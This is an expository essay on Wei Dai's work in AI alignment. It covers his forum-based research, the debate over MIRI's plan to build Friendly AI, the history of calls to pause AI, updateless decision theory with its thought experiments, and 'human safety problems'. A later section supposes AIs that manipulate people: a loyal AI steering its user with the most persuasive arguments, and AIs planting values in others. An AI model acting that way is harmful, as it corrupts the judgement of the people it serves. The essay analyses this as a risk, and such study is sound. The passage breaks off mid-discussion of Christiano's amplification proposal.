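# Wei Dai's influence on AI alignment through online discussion

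## Who Wei Dai is and how commenting became a research method

Wei Dai is a computer engineer and independent researcher who has written about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence for more than two decades, nearly always on public mailing lists and web forums, and very often in comments under other people's posts. His main subject is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Two of his ideas are well known to people who work on alignment: updateless decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose, and "human safety problems", his name for the ways human values and judgement can fail in situations unlike those that formed them. Fewer people have taken up his view that unsolved philosophical problems are a bottleneck for AI safety, and he has complained for years that hardly anyone else treats them as one.

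In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai recalls fearing an AI takeover as a first-year student, after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He assumed that smarter and harder-working people would deal with the problem, and chose to help indirectly through cryptography, by making computer networks harder to attack. In 1995 he released Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and in 1998 he described b-money, a digital currency whose users would keep a shared public ledger. The Bitcoin white paper later cited b-money, according to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. A software product earned him enough to stop paid work in his late twenties, and he has since researched whatever he liked. He guards his privacy. When Forethought released an interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an AI voice read the transcript.

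### From mailing lists to LessWrong

Dai started threads on the Cypherpunks list, for people interested in cryptography and privacy, from 1994, and on the Extropians list, for enthusiasts of radical new technology, from 1997. In January 1998 he founded everything-list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. He was already working on these lists in the way he would later work on AI. On 1 April 1999, he replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the Extropians thread *reasoning under computational limitations*, where they were discussing whether the fact that you exist should make you think it more likely that many people exist. Ten years later, similar puzzles led him to updateless decision theory.

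SL4, where Dai started threads from 2002 to 2008, was a mailing list on superintelligence and its risks. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. By "singularity" the Institute meant "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", a definition it gave in *The SIAI Voice* (2004), its newsletter. It intended to do the creating. The plan was to build a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's early name for a superintelligence designed to act on human values. (The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.)

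On 23 October 2004 Dai started an SL4 thread called "SIAI's direction" (SIAI was the Institute's acronym). He dates his opposition to the Friendly AI plan to that year, but the passage he now quotes from the thread is mild. In it, he suggested that the Institute could perhaps do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and by looking into other routes to superintelligence, such as studying human cognition and planning for intelligence amplification (enhancing human minds).

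Readers of SL4 were unlikely to be receptive to this view. In May 2003, Yudkowsky had replied in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who complained that the Institute ignored the political process. In its guide to Friendly AI, the Institute expected little good from any rules Congress might adopt. Later that month, Hibbard wrote in the same thread that most people on the list wanted no regulation of AI.

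Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality that the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. Dai left a more technical comment there in February 2009. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few axioms. Under one of them, the Axiom of Independence, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and some third thing C otherwise to one that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise.

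Yudkowsky had defended the axiom with an example. Many people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33-in-34 chance of $27,000, but when each offer has only a 34 percent chance of taking effect, the same people prefer the $27,000 gamble. In the example, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it lands above 34, the game ends; otherwise, a switch determines which offer the player gets. Before the roll, the player pays a penny to set the switch to the $27,000 gamble. If the die lands on 34 or lower, the player now prefers the certain $24,000 and pays another penny to switch back, losing two cents to return the switch to its original setting.

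Dai replied that the example was really about dynamic consistency, the property of still wanting to carry out a plan you made earlier. Independence implies dynamic consistency, but dynamic consistency does not imply Independence. So an agent could avoid losing its pennies without obeying Independence, but expected utility theory cannot be derived if the weaker requirement replaces that axiom. Dai wrote that he was afraid the axiom "cannot really be justified as a basic principle of rationality", and he guessed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had adopted it because the derivation needed it. He asked whether anyone had proposed it as a principle of rationality before then.

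One reader agreed, tentatively concluded that a rational agent need not maximise a utility function at all, and called this important news that deserved more discussion. Dai pointed the reader to two posts he had written by then. The second, from August 2009, introduced updateless decision theory. Dai has since said that the theory came partly from asking what happens if one drops the axiom, so the two-paragraph comment led to research within six months.

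Both posts appeared on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias in 2009 and where Dai has published most of his writing since. The Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research on AI safety, launched in 2018.

### Should anyone race to build Friendly AI?

Dai continued to press his 2004 objection on LessWrong. In July 2011, "Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies" described an alternative in which society could use cloning or embryo selection to raise many more people of von Neumann's ability, and meanwhile reduce the danger, for example by "attempting to delay all significant AI efforts", until those people were old enough to do the safety research. Dai has since credited the ideas behind this plan to Vinge, who discussed enhanced humans as a route to superintelligence in 1993, and to the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote about repeated embryo selection in 2009. Justin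 Shovelain had independently circulated a paper that put intelligence amplification first, and reported that most of his two dozen readers agreed or nearly did.

His main argument against the Institute's plan came from his old field, cryptography. Cryptographers publish proofs that a scheme is secure, and years later someone breaks it anyway, because the proof contained an error or made a wrong assumption about what an attacker may do. Dai thought that proving an AI design Friendly would be even harder, probably by a large margin, and that researchers would not have the decades cryptographers have had to improve. One reader replied that the comment had finally persuaded them to study practical cryptography, and was delighted to find an attack by "W. Dai" among the references of the survey Dai had recommended.

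Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was a more consequential reader. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes him as putting the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the Singularity Institute's argument that its AI was safe. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this, and quoted a comment by Dai to illustrate his thinking.

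Shulman defended the plan by saying that one of the main purposes of a small team was to have people who could stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. Other defenders responded to Dai's further worry that the mathematics of Friendly AI might help someone build an unfriendly one sooner. One LessWrong participant granted that the research might raise that risk over any given number of years, but argued that it also lowered the risk of never solving the problem. From memory, he put the chance of never solving it at about 95 percent if people did the research before anyone could emulate a human brain on a computer, and about 97 percent if they did not. By those figures, the research raises the chance of success from 3 percent to 5 percent, a large relative gain. But the figures were guesses, and the difference between them is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about either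 one.

Dai was not sure of his own side either. In August 2012, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he listed what the critics wanted the Institute to do instead: computer security, better laws, mind uploading, intelligence amplification, AI without autonomy, and so on. They could hardly all be right. He noticed that he was usually most hopeful about whichever technology he had studied least, and concluded that he could trust none of the critics, including himself, and the Institute not much more. A commenter objected that the critics' disagreement about alternatives was no reason to favour the plan they all rejected. Suppose there are 10,000 possible projects, and three critics each list ten that always include the one right answer. Together they endorse at most 28 projects, so they will almost certainly all reject a given bad one. But if each picks a favourite at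 random from their ten, all three will choose the right one only once in a thousand times. Dai replied that he had never meant to suggest otherwise. He was worried that human judgement on the whole question seemed too noisy to use.

In August 2013, Dai asked in another thread why MIRI's people so rarely answered his criticisms of their strategy. A staff member replied that such answers take enormous amounts of time. As an example, he said Bostrom would need about two and a half years to write *Superintelligence*, which would cover perhaps a tenth of the basics. Dai called this a generic excuse. He said he shared most of MIRI's assumptions and disputed one or two points per post, and asked whose criticisms were worth a reply if his were not. Yudkowsky eventually responded in that thread, and Dai said he was satisfied with the level of engagement.

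Another participant defended MIRI's current work, which was to advance the mathematics and interest academics in it, arguing that it left open whether a small team or a wide community would finish the work. Dai thought the wide community was no safer, since people who cared little about safety would use the results first. He still accepted an invitation to a MIRI workshop because he was curious where decision theory would go next. Karnofsky raised the same question as Dai in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from that October, asking whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research for everyone.

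Dai returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a post he had first pulled back into draft to look for more evidence. He argues that MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI was bad even given what people knew in 2013, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. The plan relied on MIRI's own controversial theory of what morality is. A small team could never have become confident enough that it had found every hidden problem, so it would either have left the AI switched off, making the project pointless, or switched it on recklessly. Success would have given a few people power over the world, which most people would not have agreed to if they had known. He also argues that the project drew others into the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to be heard.

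The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed, though he described his reply as a quarter devil's advocacy. He thought Dai had confused building a Friendly AI with telling people loudly that superintelligence matters. He argued that only the second plausibly sped up the race, and that Dai himself had recommended it in 2004. He agreed that the other faults were real, but said that every project to build superintelligence would share them, and that even a plan its own supporters consider terrible should be rejected only for a better one. Byrnes doubted that Dai had a better plan. Most geniuses alive today have not worked on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance dangerous AI, so a world with more geniuses might reach the same end sooner.

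Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned Dai's account of the history. He said that in about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, he had not known them to have a central plan to take over the world with an AI, and Dai softened his wording in response. But the record supports Dai on the older period. Another participant in the discussion shared a video, online since 2011, in which Yudkowsky explains the Institute's reasoning: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Habryka gave Dai some credit for seeing the problem early, and gave Shulman some too, because MIRI eventually concluded that its research was not working and stopped.

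MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which is close to what Dai wanted all along. Dai does not credit his own arguments for the change. He says that MIRI gave up its plan mainly because alignment proved technically difficult, and that his arguments never became part of the community's shared thinking. He suspects that the case for intelligence amplification failed because of Yudkowsky's confidence in building Friendly AI directly, but says he has no direct evidence of this.

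### Was Dai the first to call for a pause?

Dai lists among his main accomplishments being the first to argue for pausing AI development because making AI safe is technically difficult. He dates this argument to 2004 on SL4 and 2011 on LessWrong.

Others had called for a stop before Dai. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up certain lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard reminded SL4 of Joy's proposal in 2003 and offered regulation as a third option between prohibiting AI and leaving it alone. But Joy's reasons were different from Dai's. He feared technologies that can copy themselves, and knowledge that would let a few people do enormous damage. Dai's argument, which Joy did not make in his essay, was that well-meaning builders might be unable to make AI safe in time, or at all.

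The earlier date is weaker because, in the 2004 passage that Dai quotes, he asks the Institute to publicise the danger and explore other approaches, but does not ask anyone to pause. The 2011 proposal does use the word "delay", and applies it to all significant AI work, so 2011 is the safer date. A claim about who was first is still hard to check, because it depends on everything anyone had written on the subject by then.

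Dai has explained how he came to this view. Yudkowsky had convinced him that Friendliness was hard and that most developers would not try hard enough. He then could not believe that a small team would beat a whole world that was putting much less effort into safety. He also thought that people had to either solve the important philosophical problems before building a superintelligence or work out how to make the AI itself good at philosophy, and he expected neither to happen without a slowdown. He still argues this way, and in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum he wonders why philosophers who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10 percent do not treat the difficulty of philosophy as one more reason to stop.

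### The case for commenting

Dai mostly commented on other people's posts, and occasionally wrote up an idea when one came to him. He had been embarrassed to tell people that this was what he did all day, but in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (July 2019) he recommended it as a way to do research.

Dai's first argument for commenting is that it takes little willpower, because it feels more like play than work. It also shows you what you don't know. When you read a post in order to comment on it, you soon notice what background knowledge it assumes, and not wanting to ask a stupid question is a strong reason to learn it. Commenting keeps you up to date in the same way. Dai had not been following a colleague's research on "counterfactual oracles", a design for safer question-answering AIs, until a contest made him want to take part and he read the latest posts on the subject.

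Dai's larger claim is that commenting can produce new ideas. Someone who thinks hard about many threads at once will sometimes see how several half-finished ideas fit together, which is how Dai describes the origin of updateless decision theory. They will also sometimes carry an idea from one topic to another, which is how he arrived at "human safety problems". Arguing with people also gives you a working picture of what they believe, which you need when explaining something new to them. He suggested that organisations might pay good commenters, or at least give them some status.

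Ideas are common, however, and showing that one works usually takes long effort alone, which a comment thread does not provide. Dai's own history partly supports this. He had a first version of his decision theory before LessWrong existed. Conventional wisdom held that an agent should not cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so he had added machinery to prevent this, which made the theory complicated. Yudkowsky gave him the hint that cooperating there can be rational, and he saw that his old idea fitted a problem that another LessWrong member, Vladimir Nesov, was discussing. He then looked for a simple formulation that would handle every problem known at the time. The forum gave him the ideas he was missing, but he had been thinking about the question for years, and he did the final work himself.

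The evidence for the method also comes mostly from one man's career. Dai concedes that he may be an extreme outlier in finding comments so easy to write. The timeline of his publications can't settle the matter, because its mailing-list entries are mainly threads he started and leave out most of the replies.

In November 2025, in *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Wei Dai asked why he had so often reached a topic years before it became popular. He came to prefer the explanation that cryptography had taught him to distrust his own ideas, and that he belonged to no university or institute, so no employer gave him a reason to believe one thing rather than another. Flaws in cryptography are subtle, other people enjoy finding them, and nobody can deny them once they are out. He preferred this explanation to the possibility that he simply has unusually good intuitions. He does not credit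 raw intelligence either, and remembers struggling for three months to learn an algorithm for factoring large numbers, while another intern mastered it in the same time and was already presenting an improvement. He adds that forum life probably has distortions of its own, such as status games. He also doubts that his explanation is much use as advice, since few people can spend years in cryptography or live without a salary.

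A commenter told Dai that many of his ideas seem correct but impractical, and that less philosophical people control vastly more of the world's resources. Dai disagreed about money, saying he thought he had done rather well. But he conceded that his style was "terrible" for gaining influence, and that people had largely ignored him on any given topic for up to a decade or two.

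## Updateless decision theory: how it works and how it spread

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Dai's theory that an agent should act on the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. The theory grew out of the question of what you should believe when someone may have copied your mind.

### Which copy are you?

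In a January 1999 post titled *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai asked the everything-list to imagine a computer running a conscious AI program. If a second computer independently runs the same program on the same inputs, there should be twice as much of that conscious experience. If the second computer merely copies the first one's state after every step, the copying doubles the amount of experience if consciousness depends on information, but adds nothing if it depends on computation. The amount matters if you use it as a probability, so that the more there is of an experience, the more you should expect to be the one having it.

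A week later Dai posted the proposal that became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney, another cryptographer on the list, wrote it up in *Summary of UDASSA*. The universal distribution gives every string of bits a weight, or "measure", equal to the chance that a universal computer would print that string if you fed it a random program. This is roughly 1/2 raised to the power of the length of the shortest program that prints the string. Under the self-selection assumption, you treat your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, with high-measure ones more likely to be drawn.

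One problem is that a very short program that merely counts will eventually print every possible string, including a full description of your brain. Finney (1999) explained in the same thread that Dai's solution was to count the information needed to find the mind in the output as well as the information needed to create it. If creating it takes *c* bits and locating it takes *l* bits, its measure is about 1/2 to the power *c* + *l*. For the counting program, *c* is tiny but *l* is enormous, so the program contributes almost nothing to the mind's measure.

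By 2001 Dai doubted that anyone needed these probabilities. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer, requires a "reference class" of observers you might have been, and choosing one is a serious problem. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, described an unconscious oracle that answers questions to maximise, say, social welfare. It finds every instance of itself, across all possible worlds, that is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all of them gave it, then gives the answer with the best outcome. A person betting on a coin can likewise consider what follows if every indistinguishable instance of them takes the bet, without asking how likely heads is.

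Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that you still have to know how much experience follows heads and how much follows tails, and that any reasonable goal must concern conscious thoughts. Dai replied that people can care about any property of reality they like. He added that anthropic reasoning makes no sense apart from decisions, because nothing constrains a belief that never affects what you do.

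He then partly retreated in *SSA and game theory* (Dai 2002), which considered a prisoner's dilemma where neither player remembers which one they are. Each gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five if both defect. A lone defector gets three months and the other player ten years. If you think of yourself as both players at once, you cooperate. Because this clashed with intuition, Dai counted it against that way of thinking and went back to ordinary game theory.

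In 2007 he gave up UDASSA as well, for reasons he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you. You must guess whether it landed on 0, and your family gets financial support if you are right. Of the 100 copies of you across the ten possible outcomes, 91 are in the world where the die landed on 0, so UDASSA puts the probability of 0 at 0.91. But your family gets the money in nine worlds if you answer "no" and in only one if you answer "yes", so Dai would answer "no". He concluded that the measure of the outcomes you care about is what matters, and that you can interpret this measure simply as how much you care about them.

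A commenter later argued that 0.91 could still be the right expectation even though "no" is the right answer. That may be true, but the probability would then play no role in the choice, which was Dai's point.

### The procedure of August 2009

Two further ideas came from the LessWrong circle. One was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he had described in comments but not yet published. It dealt with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky wrote later, represents the decision-maker as a computation whose result may be correlated with other computations, such as the predictor's. The theory recommends taking only the closed box.

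The other was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

Dai's answer, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), starts from the position of an AI's decision algorithm.

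1. The algorithm knows its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string, Y.
2. It has a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, that describe the worlds it cares about. Some of them run S as a subroutine.
3. A utility function, U, gives a number to each combination of execution histories, E1, E2 and so on, that those programs might produce.
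4. For each candidate Y, the algorithm estimates how probable each combination of histories would be if S returned Y on input X. Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and left its workings open.
5. It multiplies each probability by the matching utility, adds up the results, and outputs the Y with the highest total.

Copies and predictors matter at the fourth step. If Omega's predictor runs a different program that always gives the same answer as S, choosing Y determines what that program returns, even though the agent cannot causally influence it.

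The theory is called updateless because the agent never uses X to rule out worlds. The agent can still learn. In Dai's second example, the AI must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability equal to its share of the remaining balls, which is the same probability ordinary updating would give.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If it pays on heads, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so paying is worth $4,950 more in advance. An agent that updates on seeing heads drops the tails world from its calculation, finds that paying only loses $100, and refuses. With these stakes, an agent using UDT pays even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as being a payer raises the chance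 of Omega predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

### Choosing a whole policy

The 2009 procedure picks an output only for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that different instances of the agent would coordinate anyway, because each takes its correlation with the others into account. In February 2010 he found an apparent counterexample, in which Omega has copied you and given one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing.

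If you are copy 1 and are considering A, you have to decide what choosing A implies about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and you win nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good, so you might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so you both lose.

Dai's correction, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside and choose the whole policy first. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out formally:

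EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

Here f is a policy, a function that assigns an output to every possible input. E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program, and the sum runs over all such sequences. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the programs would run exactly as in E if the agent followed f. U(E) is the utility of E, and EU(f) is the expected utility of f. The agent finds the policy with the highest EU, and only then looks at its actual input and returns the output that policy assigns to it.

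The copying game has four policies. "Always A" and "always B" win nothing, while "A if 1, B if 2" and "B if 1, A if 2" both win. The two copies run the same code, so they break the tie by picking the same winning policy, which has them choose different options.

A reader pointed out that the first version could also win if its mathematical intuition happened to include the right beliefs about the other copy. Another called this cheating because it builds in the answer. Unlike the first version, UDT1.1 guarantees that the copies will coordinate in this game, but it relies on every agent having the same code and preferences. Dai suspected that no amount of reasoning about correlations would produce a fair outcome among agents with different preferences.

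### Is it rational to pay after losing?

Nesov, who had supplied one of the theory's main ingredients, called UDT "rather vacuous". He granted that it was reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would see no reason to switch to another theory. But he thought this was true more or less by definition, and that UDT did little to explain what preferences look like or how to find the best strategy. Yudkowsky defended Dai's version because it made the right decision on the spot, without having to fix a strategy for all time from a privileged starting point. The 2010 correction weakened that defence, since a UDT1.1 agent does pick its strategy once. Nesov's complaint was largely fair, because the formula needs both M and U, and in 2009 Dai himself said that nobody knew how to assign a probability to an unproven mathematical statement, let alone work out the correlation between two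 different agents.

A more common objection is that the agent pays when it already knows it has lost. Most people would agree to pay if Omega asked before the toss and they could bind themselves. The dispute is over whether someone who made no promise should pay. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains the usual view that people can be better off being irrational. If a blackmailer knows you would refuse to pay even when refusing hurts you more, she won't blackmail you. On the usual view, you benefit from being someone who would refuse, but that doesn't make refusing rational.

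One reply, in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, is to stop presenting the matter as decision theory. You pay out of something like cooperation with your past self, and the practical recommendations stay the same. Dai's formalism also allows the reply that the utility function covers both the heads and tails worlds, so an agent that pays does get something it values, but in the other world. This won't persuade someone who cares only about the world they find themselves in, because the disagreement is then about values, and UDT already assumes an answer to it.

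The result also depends on the prior, the weights the agent gives to possible worlds before seeing anything. With a perfect predictor, paying is worthwhile only if the agent gave the tails world a weight above 1 in 101. An ordinary Bayesian agent also depends on its prior, but it can correct a bad one as evidence comes in. A UDT agent can choose policies that respond to evidence, as in the urn example, but it still judges those policies by its original weights.

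It is also unclear whose prior to use. In the comments on his 2009 post, Dai tried out a related rule under which an AI gives whatever answer its creator would have written into a giant lookup table. A reader asked about a case in which Omega had made its prediction before the creator began coding. Dai agreed that the AI would refuse to pay in that case if its creator reasoned only about causes and effects. The reader also wondered whether the AI should use the beliefs of its creator's creator, if there was one, but couldn't turn the idea into anything provable.

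### Dai's own doubts

Games between several agents troubled Dai from the start. In the same comments, he imagined two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma, with the source code hidden. He thought each designer should make their AI defect, because the two human minds were not logically linked. He argued that if everyone else's AI cooperated, a player who chose defection because of a brain lesion would take all their money. Yudkowsky answered that Dai was contradicting himself, because by predicting that all smart players would defect, he was already treating their choices as linked.

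UDT also has a problem when an agent has far more computing time than its opponent. The agent can simulate the opponent and learn its move. Its own choice then gives it no further evidence about that move, so it defects. In 2011 Dai proposed UDT2, in which an agent chooses what program to turn itself into and how long to think before doing so. When he reposted the idea, he said he was not very happy with it.

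In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023), Dai wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". People seem to have indexical values, such as caring about yourself because you are you, rather than about anyone who fits a certain description. His first problem is that UDT's utility function can't express these values. UDT also turns disagreements about anthropic reasoning into differences of preference, and he asks where those preferences come from. And it assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do.

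In another of Dai's problems, a few agents who reason only about causes join a large population of UDT agents. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a random partner, and nobody knows which kind of agent their partner is. The UDT agents cooperate because their partner is probably another UDT agent. The causal reasoners defect and do better. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the problems on his list, and he had mostly stopped working on them and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works.

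In July 2019, Dai explained that he valued decision theory research for what it could teach people about rationality and philosophy, and about how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI dangerous. He did not see it as a way to produce the correct theory to program into a superintelligence.

### How far the ideas travelled

The idea of choosing by policy predates Dai's theory. The notes to *Timeline of decision theory* quote a passage that traces it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who advocated it in 1994. They also mention a procedure similar to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. Alignment researchers took up Dai's version, which combined choosing by policy with source code, copies and logical correlation.

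The best-known theory related to UDT is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in October 2017. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Dai calls it MIRI's variant of UDT. The two theories differ on how an agent should work out what would happen if the function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. According to Soares, Dai doesn't endorse the causal graphs that Soares and Yudkowsky use for this, and hopes instead for a method based on ordinary conditional probability.

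Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies the same approach to puzzles about observers. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember earlier wakings. Philosophers dispute whether she should put the chance of heads at 1/2 or 1/3. The wiki page *UDASSA* cites Armstrong's paper for the updateless answer, which is to give no probability and ask what she should pay for a ticket that returns $1 on tails. If she cares about her total winnings over all wakings, she should pay up to 67 cents, because on tails she buys two winning tickets. This matches a 1/3 chance of heads. If she cares about the average per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents, which matches a 1/2 chance.

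In 2011 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came up with UDASSA independently. He then wrote in a note added to his post, *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, that the idea was "exactly the same as UDASSA as initially articulated by Wei Dai". Dai told him that UDASSA had been his own main approach until he gave it up for UDT.

Nearly a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, link to *Towards a New Decision Theory*. They include MIRI's 2014 research guide and *Embedded Agency* (2018), an introduction to MIRI's theoretical work. Most of the links date from the theory's first few years. Only a handful are from 2025 or 2026, including a March 2026 comment on a post about the Independence axiom, which Dai had questioned in 2009.

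Experimental work has also used agents that choose whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the learning agent keeps a set of candidate policies, works out how each would do in the worst environment it considers possible, and acts on the best. It passes both the policy and the action to the environment, which allows for Newcomb-like settings that respond to the policy itself. Unlike a UDT agent, it then updates its beliefs. Its way of choosing policies resembles UDT's, but that isn't evidence that the idea came from Dai.

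Dai thinks the theory could have drawn more interest from academic philosophers. He believes MIRI made a mistake by presenting functional decision theory as a clear advance, and that it might have done better to tell philosophers that their one big open problem, Newcomb's, had become a list of open problems.

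## Human safety problems and the need for AI that is good at philosophy

Dai's other well-known idea is that an AI that faithfully does what its user wants could still lead to disaster, because users have "human safety problems". The wiki page *Human safety problem* records his suggestion to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

### How a loyal AI could corrupt its user

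Dai set out the argument in a short December 2018 post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to fool them, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a program misidentifies the object. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses, since people also learned their values from a limited range of experience.

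A loyal AI could unintentionally push its user outside that range. It could give its user so much power so quickly that the user's moral development can't keep up. It could invent pleasures far more addictive than video games. When it tries to work out what its user would like most, it searches for the options and arguments that win the strongest approval, and the same kind of search finds adversarial examples.

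A commenter on a companion post objected that gut instinct is a good safety check, since it would lead you to reject a grand theory of society that required killing a whole class of people. Dai answered with a case in which nobody has experience to guide their instincts. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you switch it off? Does it help if you save the game first but never intend to resume it? What if you can't save it, but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game on the same machine? Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because if the creatures don't matter, you may be wasting resources that could have done a lot of good.

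Suppose you ask a loyal and extremely persuasive AI for advice. It could probably build a convincing case for either answer. If it gives you the one you find most satisfying, you might end a world full of happy creatures and feel no guilt, without the AI ever lying to you or disobeying you. A more cautious AI could ask you what you think instead, but Dai pointed out that it may not know how to ask without corrupting you.

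In Dai's case, the AI does what its user wants, but what the user wants has gone wrong. This can happen even if the user is trying hard to do the right thing. It differs from the failure of an AI with the wrong goal, which would work against the user, and from ordinary misuse, in which someone with bad intentions uses an AI to hurt other people.

The other problem in the post is deliberate manipulation, which is closer to misuse. In a world with many AIs, their owners have a strong incentive to use them to change other people's values. A victim's own AI might then carry out the values an attacker had planted. Dai expects attackers to have the advantage. An AI can easily learn to manipulate someone, because it can check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to act on them. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the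 difference. People could refuse all contact with the outside world, but then they would stop learning from others. Someone who is sure of a simple goal loses little by cutting off contact, so Dai thinks the contest favours people who have stopped asking whether they are right.

One reader asked how a value system could be wrong about itself. A program that mistakes a turtle for a rifle is wrong about the turtle, but if human values are the standard, what could they be wrong about? Dai admitted that he didn't know how to put this formally, but his intuition was that people's values make sense only in a small region of possible situations and become more or less random outside it, and it seems wrong to treat the random part as what someone really values. This is the least finished step in the argument, because it needs a standard that a corrupted person falls short of, perhaps what they would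 have concluded after long and careful thought, and philosophers don't agree on what that standard is.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the parallel with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Dai replied that some arguments are persuasive but wrong, and that intuition and reasoning can fail at the same time. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such failures in others. Shah largely agreed, but observed that human reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one in which it evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Nobody has measured how much this difference helps. Dai has asked for empirical evidence on how serious human safety problems are.

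His companion post offered a partial remedy, which he credits to a hint from Vladimir Nesov. The AI's final goal would be to do what a group of idealised humans would conclude, for example emulated brains living in a safe and familiar virtual world. Since running that simulation would at first take more resources than anyone had, the AI would learn from actual people in the meantime. If those people became corrupted, the AI might eventually grow powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out its instructions from its final goal.

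Even without any influence from AI, people may not be looking for moral truth. In "Morality is Scary" (2021), Dai considered competition for status as a source of moral belief. If people hold many of their moral views because those views earn them admiration from their group, an AI that helps them act on those views may mainly help them compete for status. Giving people more time to reflect would not obviously fix this unless they also wanted to find out whether they were wrong.

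### What Christiano changed

Part of this thinking came from a long argument with Paul Christiano over his main proposal for alignment, iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI assistant, and combining the answers. In the distillation step, the designers train a new model to give the same answers directly and quickly. The new model becomes the assistant for the next round, so the person and assistants can handle harder questions each time. Christiano wanted the system to remain corrigible, meaning roughly that it helps its user and leaves the user in control. He was not trying to write human values into it.

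The person who splits up a task might be vulnerable to a corrupting input, so Christiano proposed showing them only small pieces of it. He accepted that this would produce an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to "the billion most common queries".

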